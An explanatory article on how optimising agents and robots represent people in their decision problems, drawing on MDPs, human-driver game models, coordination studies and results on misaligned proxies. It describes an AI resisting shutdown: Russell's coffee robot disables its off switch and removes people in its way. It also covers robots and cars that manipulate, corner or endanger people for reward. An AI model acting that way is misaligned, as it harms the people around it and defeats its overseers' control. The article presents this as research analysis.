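# How Optimising Agents Model People: As Environment, Obstacles, Means or Sources of Goals

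## Agents, environments and the place of people in them

An optimising agent is a system that chooses actions by how well their predicted results score on an objective. Chess programs, warehouse robots and language models that carry out tasks on a computer all fit this description to some degree. Most such systems work among people, who can affect the results of an action by blocking a corridor, answering a question, pressing an off switch or deciding what counts as success. Robotics, decision theory and AI safety research study how an agent's calculations represent people and how the resulting plans affect them. These fields share a small set of concepts, mostly from the theory of sequential decisions.

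### A robot sent for coffee

The basic formal object is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function that attaches a number to what happens. In the textbook account by Sutton and Barto (2018), *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the agent receives some representation of the current state, picks an action, and one time step later receives a reward and finds itself in a new state. "Markov" refers to a condition on the states: each must contain everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. A policy is a rule for choosing actions given the state. The agent's objective is the expected return, a sum of rewards in which a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 can make later rewards count for less:

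E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, a survey first published in 1999, explained MDPs through an office robot that brings its user coffee and mail. Here is a household version. The owner, working in the study, asks a robot for coffee. The robot is carrying a full mug back from the kitchen through a narrow hallway, where a guest stands talking on the phone. The state records where the robot is, whether it holds coffee, whether the owner has coffee, and whether the guest is in the way. The robot can move, wait, speak or hand over the mug. It earns 10 points when the owner gets the coffee and loses 1 point for every time step, with no discounting.

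From where the guest stands, the study is three steps away. A detour through the garden takes nine steps, for a return of 1. If the guest wanders off with probability 1/4 at each step, waiting adds four steps on average, for an expected return of 3. If she steps aside four times in five when asked, asking adds 1.25 steps on average, for an expected return of 5.75. Shoving past her adds no steps and returns 7, so shoving is optimal. If a collision is penalised by 5 points, shoving returns 2 and asking becomes optimal.

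The transition probabilities (the 1/4 and the four in five) reflect the guest's habits, but her interest in not being knocked over is part of this calculation only if the reward function includes it.

### Everything outside the agent

Sutton and Barto count anything an agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of its environment, however much the agent knows about it. A robot's motors and sensors are therefore usually part of its environment, and so is the computation of its reward, even when the agent knows exactly how that computation works. ICLR Blogposts' *Key Definitions* (2026) applies the same definition to agents that operate a computer, whose environment includes operating systems, browsers and applications.

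People are therefore part of the environment by definition. The environment includes the guest and the owner, as well as the hallway and the robot's own wheels. This definition does not imply anything about how the robot will treat any of them.

An obstacle is a part of the environment without which the agent could score higher, so it makes little sense to ask whether an agent treats people as environment *or* as obstacles. The guest on the phone is both. If she offered to hold the study door open, she would still be part of the environment, but a help rather than an obstacle.

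The definition leaves open how much detail the model gives a person, and modellers have often given very little. Boutilier and colleagues represented their user by one true-or-false variable, whether a request for coffee is outstanding, and an event that can make it true. They classed both other agents' actions and natural processes as exogenous events, which a modeller can fold into the transition probabilities. The coffee robot in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019) has six true-or-false variables and four actions, and the person appears only as "user has coffee". Sutton and Barto's recycling robot can wait for someone to bring it an empty can, but the model represents the office workers who bring cans by a single number, the expected count of cans per waiting period.

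Treating people as part of the environment is good modelling for many purposes. In their textbook chapter *Agents Situated in Environments*, Poole and Mackworth separate purposive agents, which have preferences, from everything else, which they call "nature". The modeller assumes that something is one or the other to suit the application, so a drug-sniffing dog may need to be modelled as having purposes when another dog may not. The modeller has the same choice with people. A richer model gives the person a separate part of the state and her own reward function, as Dragan (2017) does in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* for robots that must predict how people will respond to them.

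Using an MDP does not encourage a modeller to make the richer choice. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) argue that the field has a standard mathematical model of an environment (the MDP and its relatives) but none of an agent. They are concerned with artificial agents, but the same problem applies to people. A person who plans and has aims is treated as part of the environment, and the modeller must add by hand any structure she has there.

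### Three questions that people run together

Discussions of how machines "see" people tend to mix three separate matters:

- Does the agent predict what people will do?
- Does its objective depend on what happens to people?
- What does its best plan do to people?

An agent makes predictions using its world model. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, uses the term broadly, for a learned representation of some aspects of an environment that supports understanding, prediction or decisions, and notes that it need not cover every aspect. A coffee robot could have an excellent model of the hallway that doesn't represent guests.

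How long could it get away with that? Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model more narrowly, as an approximation of the transition function with bounded error, and prove that agents of sufficiently general competence must have one. Their agent takes a goal made up of as many as n sub-goals in sequence, and reaches it with at least (1 − δ) times the probability that the best possible agent would manage. They show how to recover the environment's transition probabilities from such an agent's policy alone. The method is to present the agent with either-or goals and observe which branch it goes for, since the choice carries information about which branch is likelier to succeed. For a transition with true probability P, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

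√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If the guest steps aside half the time, and the robot performs optimally on goals of up to 51 stages, the estimate is off by at most 0.1. If the robot succeeds only half as often as the best possible agent, the maximum error rises to about 0.14.

The theorem assumes a finite, fully observed environment with fixed transition probabilities, in which every state is reachable from every other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of the state. People can violate the assumption of fixed probabilities, as when a guest grows more irritated each time a robot beeps at her and her irritation is not part of the state. Richens and colleagues also prove that the result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, and their bound allows large relative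 errors about rare events. So under these assumptions, if a robot runs long and varied errands among people, its policy will encode how they commonly behave, but the policy of a robot that has learned a single errand by trial and error may not.

Whether the agent's objective depends on people is a separate fact, and so is the effect of its best plan, meaning the plan that is best by the agent's own objective and predictions. The coffee robot can illustrate every combination.

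| The robot | Its best plan leaves the guest no worse off | Its best plan leaves the guest worse off |
|---|---|---|
| does not predict the guest; objective has no term for her | The quickest route happens to run through the garden | The quickest route runs through the spot where she stands |
| predicts the guest; objective has no term for her | A collision would spill the coffee, so the robot steers round her | She will jump aside if the robot drives at her fast, so it does |
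| does not predict the guest; objective has a term for her | Past penalties for collisions have left it with a fixed habit of using the garden | Collisions cost points, but it has no forecast of when she will step out of a doorway |
| predicts the guest; objective has a term for her | Her comfort earns points and her call is nearly over, so it waits | Complaints picked up by its microphone cost points, so it shuts her in the kitchen, out of earshot |

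How the robot's best plan affects the guest depends on the robot's predictions, its objective and facts about the house, such as the width of the hallway and how easily coffee spills. A robot can be good at predicting people without having any regard for them, and an objective with no term for people does not necessarily lead to harm.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends a general version of the claim that an agent can predict people without caring about them. His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence, meaning skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal. He allows for weak constraints, since a very unintelligent system might be unable to have complex motivations. He also notes that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, so it doesn't help predict which combinations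 engineers will build.

### Final goals, instrumental goals and the origin of objectives

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something further. The coffee robot's final goal is for its owner to have coffee. Reaching the kitchen and getting the guest out of the hallway are instrumental goals. Bostrom observes that an agent with no final goal of surviving would still, under a fairly wide range of conditions, have survival as an instrumental goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell illustrates this in Scientific American's *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (2016) with a robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee once somebody has switched it off, so it has an incentive to disable the switch and even to remove people who might interfere. Researchers have published both proofs of and objections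 to the claim that agents with many different final goals would converge on the same instrumental goals.

In an MDP, the distinction is between reward and value, where the value of a state is the return the agent can expect from then on. A full mug in the kitchen earns no reward but has a high value. Sutton and Barto advise against rewarding such intermediate states, which designers are often tempted to do because it speeds up learning. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture them even when doing so loses the game.

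Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, show how badly an agent can perform when its designer rewards a means as if it were an end. Their example has three states: a common state worth 0, a stepping stone worth −1 and a final goal worth a large amount M. The agent has only a small chance of leaving the common state at each step, must pass through the stepping stone to reach the goal, and then returns to the common state. If M is 100 and the chance of leaving is 1 in 100, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99 points, just under 1 per step. If the designer mistakenly credits the stepping stone with 5 points, staying there appears to earn 5 per step, while cycling appears to earn about 1. The agent therefore stays on the stepping stone, where its true score is −1 per step, the lowest possible. The effect depends on the agent seldom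 being able to revisit the goal and being able to stay on the stepping stone, and Marklund and colleagues prove it only for this example. But the coffee robot's designer can make the same kind of mistake with people. If clear hallways earn points because they help the robot deliver coffee, it has a reason to keep guests out of the hallway even on days when nobody wants coffee.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the environment as a decision process without a reward function, and notes that the environment alone does not determine which behaviour matches the user's intentions. In the same house with the same guest, a robot could be meant to fetch coffee, clean or keep burglars out. Somebody therefore has to supply the objective. In reinforcement learning, this is usually done through reward specification, which means choosing the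 signal that measures how well the agent is doing.

Sutton and Barto's reward hypothesis is that maximising a cumulative numerical reward can capture everything we mean by goals and purposes. Abel and colleagues accept this only with conditions. Drawing on earlier proofs, they explain that a standard reward function can represent a set of preferences only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. One of these, completeness, requires that for any two outcomes, either one is preferred or both are ranked equally. An owner who thinks that a guest's dignity and a hot drink cannot be weighed against each other therefore cannot express that view as a reward.

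An agent may pursue the wrong objective even when the specification is faultless. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates goal misspecification, in which developers or users give the system an imperfect proxy for what they intended, from goal misgeneralisation, in which the system learns the wrong lesson from its training. In its example of misgeneralisation, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

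To tell whether an agent's objective depends on people, one has to examine both what the designers specified and what the agent learned, because the two can differ. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes two experiments in which they did. In the first, an agent was rewarded only for visiting coloured spheres in the correct order, and it trained alongside an expert bot that already followed that order. When the researchers swapped in a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following it and accumulated negative reward. In the second, they gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples in which it had to ask a user for two unknown values before doing a sum. Given 6 + 2, it asked the user "What's 6?" The specified tasks gave no credit for following a partner or asking needless questions, yet the learned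 behaviour involved the partner and the user. Shah and colleagues attribute a goal to a system whenever its behaviour is consistent with pursuing that goal, without requiring any inner representation of it, so "learned objective" here describes only how the system behaves.

A person can have any of the following roles in an agent's decision problem, and will often have several at once:

- a moving object, whose path the agent forecasts much as it would forecast a rolling trolley's (richer models add her reactions and her aims);
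- background, when the objective gives the same score whatever happens to her;
- a source of reward, when her approval or her ratings supply the signal that the agent maximises;
- an obstacle, when the agent could score higher if she were absent or unable to act in some respect;
- a means, when the agent's plan raises its score by way of an effect on her;
- a source of the goal itself, when her intentions define success and the agent has to find out what they are.

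## Three ways to model a person: moving object, responsive system, agent with aims

A mobile robot or self-driving car can treat a person as a moving obstacle. It usually forecasts where she will be over the next few seconds and plans a path that avoids her. Sadigh (2020), in *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles*, says the self-driving industry commonly treats people as external disturbances, like moving obstacles. But people also react to the robot. Dragan blames the obstacle model for overcautious cars that never get to merge onto a highway or that get stuck at four-way stops.

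### A game with two players

Dragan starts instead from a game between the robot and the person. The state x describes the world, the robot and the person. At each step the robot takes an action a, the person takes an action b, and both actions can affect both rewards:

robot's reward: r(x, a, b; θ)

person's reward: h(x, a, b; φ)

The parameters θ and φ represent whatever shapes each side's preferences, such as how much a driver minds braking. Neither side necessarily knows the other's parameters. Capital R and H are the total rewards over the planning period, and when they are used, a and b are whole sequences of actions.

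In principle the robot could predict the person by solving this game. Dragan gives three reasons for not trying. The computation is intractable. When the two reward functions differ, the game has many equilibria (pairs of plans that neither side would gain by abandoning alone), and the robot cannot tell which one the person has in mind. And people do not make everyday decisions by solving games. Robots therefore need approximations, and these differ in what they let the person's actions depend on:

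- In a model of a moving object, b is a fixed sequence, the same whatever the robot does.
- In a model of a responsive system, b is a function of the situation and the robot's behaviour, for example a neural network fitted to recordings of people.
- In a model of an agent with aims, b is whatever best serves a reward function that the model attributes to the person.

A fitted function and a reward function may give identical predictions in ordinary conditions but different ones when circumstances change. Suppose that in all the recordings drivers brake when a car cuts in, because the next lane was always full. If that lane is empty today, the fitted function may well still predict that the driver will brake, while a model with a reward function can predict that she will change lanes instead.

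### Perfect and short-sighted collaborators

The easiest way to give the person aims is to assume that she has the robot's. The robot then looks for the best joint plan:

(a, b) = arg max over a and b of R(x, a, b)

"Arg max" means the choice that makes the quantity largest. Dragan compares this to pretending the person is a set of extra joints that the robot can move. The prediction is usually wrong from the first step, since people have other preferences and make mistakes, but the robot can work out a new plan for them both whenever the person departs from the old one.

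Dragan and colleagues tested how far replanning makes up for the bad prediction. They recruited 234 people online to work with a robot avatar on travelling-salesman problems, where the aim is to visit a set of targets as quickly as possible. Each person worked with three versions of the robot. The "fixed" robot carried out its part of the original joint plan whatever the person did. The "reactive" robot replanned each time the person reached a target. The "predictive" robot inferred from the person's movements which target she was heading for and replanned before she arrived. Teams finished significantly faster with the reactive robot than with the fixed one, and the predictive robot did better still. So a crude assumption about someone's aims can work well if the robot keeps checking it against what she does.

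A more realistic collaborator shares the robot's goal but looks only one step ahead. Her predicted response to the robot's action at time t is

βₜ(aₜ) = arg max over b of r(xₜ, aₜ, b)

The robot chooses actions so that these short-sighted responses add up to a good overall result. Dragan's example is a robot handing someone a mug. People tend to grasp a mug in whatever way is most comfortable at that moment, even if they will have to twist an arm or change grip to put it on a shelf. The robot can hold the mug at an angle that makes the most comfortable grasp also suitable for putting it on the shelf. It gets the person to act differently without asking her, in this case for her own benefit.

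### Merging in front of a driver

Drivers on a highway do not share the car's goal. For this case Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, gave the driver a reward function of her own, which they estimated from recorded driving. Their model assumes that she takes the car's plan as given and chooses her best response to it:

β(a) = arg max over b of H(x, a, b)

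The car then picks the plan that turns out best for itself once she has responded:

best plan = arg max over a of R(x, a, β(a))

For example, a robot car is trying to move into the left lane, where a driver is approaching from slightly behind. The car can merge ahead of her, or slow down and merge behind her. She can brake or keep her speed.

| Robot car | Driver | Car's reward | Driver's reward |
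|---|---|---|---|
| merges ahead | brakes | 10 | 3 |
| merges ahead | keeps her speed | −100 | −100 |
| merges behind | brakes | 1 | 3 |
| merges behind | keeps her speed | 4 | 5 |

If the car models the driver as a moving object that will keep its present speed, it expects a crash if it merges ahead, so it merges behind and earns 4. If it models her as responding to its plan, it predicts that she will brake to avoid the crash, since 3 is better than −100. It merges ahead and earns 10, and she gets 3 instead of 5. A poster by Sadigh and colleagues shows the same contrast between a car that treats the driver as a moving obstacle and merges behind her, and a car that models her response and merges ahead, anticipating that she will brake.

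Under the perfect-collaborator model, the car also merges ahead here, but for a bad reason, since the model assumes that the driver wants the car to earn its 10 points. If the gap is a little wider, keeping her speed leads only to a near miss. The car counts that as a loss of 20 points, but a bold driver counts it as a loss of only 4, so she now prefers it to braking. A car that predicts her best response stays behind her, while one that treats her as a collaborator pulls out and loses 20 points.

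Steering and braking are continuous, so the real planner works with slopes. In her doctoral thesis, Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, derives how the car's total reward changes with a small change in its plan:

dR/da = ∂R/∂a + (∂R/∂b) · β′(a)

β′(a) = −(∂²H/∂b²)⁻¹ · ∂²H/∂b∂a

The term β′(a) measures how much the driver's response changes when the car's plan changes. It is zero if the car models the driver as a moving object. Suppose that a driver likes to travel at 30 metres per second and equally likes to match the speed a of the robot car in front of her, so that H = −(b − 30)² − (b − a)². The formula then gives β′(a) = 1/2. Every metre per second that the robot car takes off its own speed takes half a metre per second off hers, so the car can partly control her speed by changing its own.

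Sadigh tested whether real people respond in this way. Ten licensed drivers drove in a simulator with a steering wheel and pedals. In the control condition, the robot car's reward was for avoiding collisions and keeping up its speed. In the experimental condition it also earned reward for a particular effect on the person. There were three scenarios:

- The car earned more the slower the driver went. It pulled in front of her, and drivers went significantly slower than in the control condition (F(1,160) = 228.54, p < 0.0001).
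- The car earned more the further left, or in another version the further right, the driver went. It straddled two lanes, and drivers moved over in the intended direction (F(2,227) = 55.58, p < 0.0001).
- The car earned more if the driver crossed an intersection first. It backed up slightly, and significantly more drivers went first (χ²(1,129) = 106.41, p < 0.0001).

The drivers' reactions were in the planned direction but did not match the model's predictions exactly. The sample was small and the two cars compared had different rewards, so the experiment shows that a car can produce the effects it is rewarded for, but not that modelling drivers' responses works better than avoiding drivers as obstacles. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) reports that a car that accounts for a driver's responses when planning is more efficient than one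 that treats her as a moving obstacle. Sadigh and colleagues also found that a car with no special reward for influencing people will merge in front of a driver to reach its destination faster.

The plan depends on the driver paying attention. If the driver in the table has a probability p of looking at her phone and not braking, merging ahead has an expected reward of 10(1 − p) − 100p, which exceeds the 4 points for merging behind only when p is below about 5.5%. At p = 10% the car should stay behind, unless it can find out more. If edging towards her lane reduces the reward by 1 point and reveals whether she is attentive, the car can merge ahead when she is and behind when she isn't, for an expected reward of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 − 1 = 8.4.

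Sadigh's thesis describes a car that does this kind of probing. Its objective includes a bonus for reducing its uncertainty about the human driver, so it nudges into the driver's lane, brakes in front of them or inches into an intersection to see how they respond. Eight people drove with it, sometimes attentively and sometimes while playing a game on a phone. The probing car distinguished attentive from distracted driving significantly better than a car that only watched. Sadigh also reports that the car's ordinary reward, which traded off safety against reaching its goal, was insufficient, and in some cases the car came dangerously close to the human-driven vehicle or collided with it.

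### Agents that have only met themselves

Planners like these begin with data about drivers, but many game-playing agents learn without data about people, by playing against copies of themselves. Some of them beat human experts. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two toy games to explain why this training can work in competition and fail in cooperation. In the competitive game, the agent expects a perfect opponent and chooses a branch worth 3 points, but the human makes a mistake and the agent gets 7. In the cooperative game, the agent chooses the branch where a perfect partner would bring them both 8 points, but they get 1 because the human makes a mistake.

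To test this, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup and serve it for a shared reward of 20 points. For each of five kitchen layouts, the researchers recorded pairs of people playing about 16 games. They trained one neural network to imitate human play on half of the recordings, and a second on the other half to stand in for a person in tests. They then compared an agent trained with the first imitator against agents trained with copies of themselves or with a population of other agents.

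The agents that had never trained with human data did very well when paired with their own kind and far worse with the stand-in human. Sixty people recruited online then each played all five layouts with one type of agent. The agent trained with the imitator scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population-trained agent (p < 0.01). It scored highest in three layouts and roughly matched the better of the other agents in the remaining two.

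Some of the failures look like a lack of consideration, though nothing in the agents' training concerned it. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents usually acted as if traffic would go one way during a given part of the task. People had no such preference, so the agents kept colliding with them until the people gave way. In another layout, the self-play agent used only the top pot, and it waited for its partner to deliver a soup from that pot while the partner was filling the bottom one.

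Carroll and colleagues placed the imitator inside the environment and treated its choices as part of the dynamics, so the more successful agent learned about people as a responsive system rather than as agents with aims. That was enough for it to lead in some situations and follow in others. It tended to adapt to the person's choice of route when carrying onions, but kept to the shorter path when carrying a plate to the pot, even with a person in the way.

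A model of people can also be worse than no model. When the researchers gave a planning algorithm the exact model of its partner, its score improved. When they gave it the first imitator as its model and paired it with the second, it got stuck in loops. They also concede that the imitator's erratic play might instead explain their main result, by exposing the agent to a wider variety of situations. They think this is unlikely because the population-trained agents had varied partners and still did badly.

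Later work has put more emphasis on variety among training partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent, CoMeDi, that learns to play with partners who follow many different conventions. In a study with 25 users in the ring-shaped kitchen, CoMeDi was the only one of four agents to beat the average score of 3.25 that people achieved with an expert human partner (p = 0.045). This suggests that enough variety among artificial partners can partly replace the human data that Carroll and colleagues relied on.

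But training with partners who pursue the same goal in different ways does not prepare an agent for partners who want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example with an agent trained on a pool of partners that all played for the highest score. Its human partner dislikes onions and is making tomato soup. The agent ignores this and adds onions, which produces a worthless mixed soup. The paper proposes adding partners with odd preferences to the pool. A more recent approach, *CooT* (2025), uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, to adapt to its partner from what it observes during play, without further training.

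### When the other party is learning too

The results with real people were weaker than those with the stand-in human, and Carroll and colleagues guess that this was because real people adapted. In a cramped kitchen, the self-play agents always took the same route to the serving hatch, even when someone was standing in the way. People learned this and kept clear. The researchers had modelled human behaviour as fixed in order to preserve the Markov condition. The imitator therefore could not learn as people did, and an agent trained with it could not learn to take advantage of people who adapt.

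An agent that treats other learners as part of a fixed environment is called an independent learner. The probability that it sees of moving from state s to state s′ after its own action a mixes two things, how the world works and how the person behaves:

P(s′ | s, a) = Σ over b of π(b | s) · P(s′ | s, a, b)

Here π(b | s) is the probability that the person takes action b in state s. If she changes her behaviour, the left-hand side changes even though the physical world works as before. The agent's estimates are then out of date, and the policy it was converging on may no longer be the best one. Researchers call such an environment non-stationary.

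The coffee robot can cause this itself. If guests step aside with probability q each time it asks, asking earns 7 − 1/q points on average. At the original q = 4/5, that beats the 3 points for waiting, so the robot asks everyone, all day. Frequent visitors get tired of being asked, and q falls to 1/5. Asking now earns only 2 points on average, so waiting is better. The robot's estimates were accurate when it made them, but became inaccurate because it acted on them.

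Two learners can keep blocking each other if each predicts the other's next move from its last. Suppose a robot and a guest meet head-on in a hallway, both on the window side. Each expects the other to stay there, so both step to the wall side. They meet again, and both return to the window side for the same reason. People usually escape this loop because one of them hesitates.

Training an agent with copies of itself does not remove the difficulty. The copies may eventually settle into a convention and stop changing their behaviour, but the convention holds only among them. Carroll and colleagues cite agents that learned the cooperative card game Hanabi together and came to use the hints "red" and "yellow" to mean that a player's newest card was playable. No human partner would understand this at once.

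The obvious fix is to model the person's learning as well, by adding her habits or current strategy to the state. This improves the agent's predictions and also gives it more influence over her. A car that predicts only a driver's next reaction can plan to make her brake, while one that also predicts how she learns could plan to train her, over many encounters, to give way.

### When a model treats something as an agent

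The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished between strategies for predicting a system. Taking the physical stance means predicting the system from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. Taking the intentional stance means treating it as if it were a rational agent and predicting what it will do given its beliefs and desires. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) presents the intentional stance as worth taking when it gives better predictions than the physical stance. The intentional stance is a forecasting method, and using it on someone implies nothing about whether her desires matter.

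Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned this idea into a calculation. They describe a "device" directly by its outputs for given inputs, and an "agent" by the function that it optimises. An observer who starts with even odds watches the system and applies Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = A / (A + D)

A is the probability of the observed behaviour, averaged over all the agent descriptions the observer considers, and D is the same for device descriptions. A device description fits a falling stone better, because "it wants to reach the ground" does not explain why the path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo only maps positions to moves, yet "it wants to win" describes it far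 more briefly than a list of its weights does.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving among four balloons in a small grid. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device description by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured the agent description by about 940 to one. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. An observer who allows for changes of goal classes it as an agent, while one who assumes a single goal finds the device description better. The same would happen with a guest who sets off for the kitchen and turns back to answer the door. The classification depends partly on the observer, which Orseau and colleagues present as a feature of their definition.

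Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) make two objections in *Discovering Agents*. First, if a system makes only one yes-or-no choice, the description of its behaviour is already so short that mentioning a goal cannot shorten it. Second, judging only by actual behaviour can lead us to mistake luck for purpose, as with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. They propose instead that agents are systems that would act differently if their actions had different effects. The rock is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same if the pipe were wider.

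Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse on ice, with cheese to its right with probability 0.9 and otherwise to its left. The mouse ends up on the side it chooses with probability 0.75. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and going left with probability 0.3. If an experimenter changes the setup so that the cheese is usually on the left, a mouse that is an agent will switch sides, provided it can learn of the change. They prove that, under certain assumptions, experiments of this kind can identify which variables in a system are decisions and which are the goals those decisions serve. The assumptions are demanding, and one of them is that every agent responds optimally to every change.

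By this criterion people are agents, since they usually change their behaviour when they learn that its consequences have changed. A thermostat is not an agent, unless we count its designers as part of the system, because they would have built it differently for a different heater. A trained policy that no longer learns is generally not an agent either, although the training process that produced it is.

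Applied to the models inside robots, the criterion shows that Sadigh's model represents a driver as acting for the sake of something, while Carroll's imitation model of a cook does not. Sadigh's model predicts the driver's actions from her reward function, so the prediction would change if braking or swerving came to have different results. The imitation cook would go on fetching onions even if a new rule made onion soup worthless.

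Some researchers doubt that there is a fact about whether a system is an agent. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) argues that a theory of agency should cover thermostats, even if sceptics are right that thermostats lack some important property. Its companion, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), holds that a given system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and questions whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle. Whether or not agency depends on the observer, a robot's designers can choose to predict a person from her aims, and that choice affects what the robot does.

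### Prediction without regard

A robot can model people as having aims and use those aims only to predict what they will do. In Sadigh's equations, the car uses the driver's reward function H, inside β(a), to predict her actions, and then maximises R.

This gives her little protection. If braking took 50 points from the driver in the lane-merge table instead of 2, she would end up with −45, which is still better than the −100 of a crash. The car would therefore predict that she will brake, and it would merge ahead as before. Even though the car models her perfectly, her larger loss does not change its plan. The car's own aversion to collisions does protect her. In Sadigh's 2020 example, a car that senses that a driver is distracted does not merge in front of her.

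Better prediction can make a self-driving car more intrusive. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) compares three planners for a car approaching a slower driver from behind. With a short planning horizon, the car accelerates, brakes and stays behind her. With a longer horizon and a planner that assumes she will keep to her lane, the car changes lanes and overtakes. When the planner also models how she might move sideways, the car tailgates her to make her change lanes, and overtakes only if that fails. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) notes that optimising a car's own reward can "implicitly manipulate" what a human driver does, and proposes using this to increase road capacity.

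Modelling people as agents can benefit them. The robot with the mug needed a model of people's short-sightedness to spare them an awkward twist of the arm, and the self-play cooks, which had no realistic model of people, kept walking into them. A car can use the same understanding of a driver to get her through an intersection first or to push her out of her lane, depending on its reward function.

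Regard for her has to be added as a separate quantity, most simply by having the car maximise R + wH, where the weight w sets how much her reward counts. Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018), in *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, built a planner of this general kind. Its "selfishness factor" controls how much the other driver's reward counts in the car's planning, and they tried six settings of it with 21 people. In the original table, merging ahead is worth 10 + 3w and merging behind 4 + 5w, so the car gives way only if w is above 3, meaning each of her points counts more than three of its own. When braking loses her 50 points, any weight above 0.12 keeps the car behind her.

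## Goals that leave people out

A car that maximises R + wH is indifferent to the other driver when w is zero. In general, an agent is indifferent to a person's welfare if its objective gives the same score to any two outcomes that differ only in her welfare. It may still predict her welfare very well. *RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (2020) gives evidence that agents trained among people learn what those people prefer because they need this knowledge to reach their own goals. The paper proposes using that knowledge to build a reward function.

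An agent may greatly change things that its objective leaves out. Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, argued that when an objective depends on only some of the variables in a problem, an optimising system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". Suppose the coffee robot's objective counts delivery time but not noise. More motor power always makes the robot a little faster and a little louder, and the noise doesn't lower its score, so it runs at full power. Noise becomes extreme because it is linked to speed. A variable with no link to the score could end up anywhere, including where it started, so Russell says "often" rather than "always".

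*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) quotes an earlier warning that an agent whose goal leaves people out might cause major disruption if doing so gave it "even a tiny advantage" at its task.

### A theorem about omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) formalises the claim. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world, and her utility U rises with each of them. She gives a robot a proxy objective that rises with some of the attributes and does not depend on the rest. All the attributes draw on shared resources, so they cannot all rise indefinitely. Each also has a minimum value. The robot changes the world gradually until the proxy reaches or approaches its highest feasible value.

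Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute the proxy includes. That would raise the proxy, so the process would not have settled.

This need not be bad, because the floor may be high enough to be acceptable. The second theorem shows when it causes harm. It assumes that, for any level of utility, the feasible states at or above that level form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, for any level of utility, however low, any proxy of the kind described and any omitted attribute, optimising the proxy eventually brings utility down to that level or below if the attribute's floor is low enough. The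 compactness condition is also necessary. Without it, a robot can push some proxy to its limit while utility keeps returning to a fixed level. Diminishing returns and some technical assumptions are enough to satisfy the condition.

For example, a delivery robot and the people in a house share a hallway for 16 hours a day. The robot has it for x hours and the people have it for y, so x + y ≤ 16. Each doubling of either number is worth one point to the owner:

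U = log₂ x + log₂ y

The robot's objective counts only x.

| Robot's hours (its score) | People's hours | Owner's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 4.81 |
| 8 | 8 | 6.00 |
| 14 | 2 | 4.81 |
| 15 | 1 | 3.91 |
| 15.75 | 0.25 | 1.98 |
| 15.999 | 0.001 | −5.97 |

With log₂ x and log₂ y as the two attributes, this example meets the theorem's conditions. The robot's first six extra hours benefit the owner, and the next six cancel the benefit. The last step in the table raises the robot's score by less than 2% and lowers the owner's utility by almost 8 points. The outcome depends heavily on the floor. If a locked door guaranteed people 4 hours, the robot would stop at 12, and the owner's utility would be 5.58, which is higher than at the start.

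Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but their proxy covers only the first two. In the simulation, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly. It eventually falls below its starting level whichever two attributes the proxy covers.

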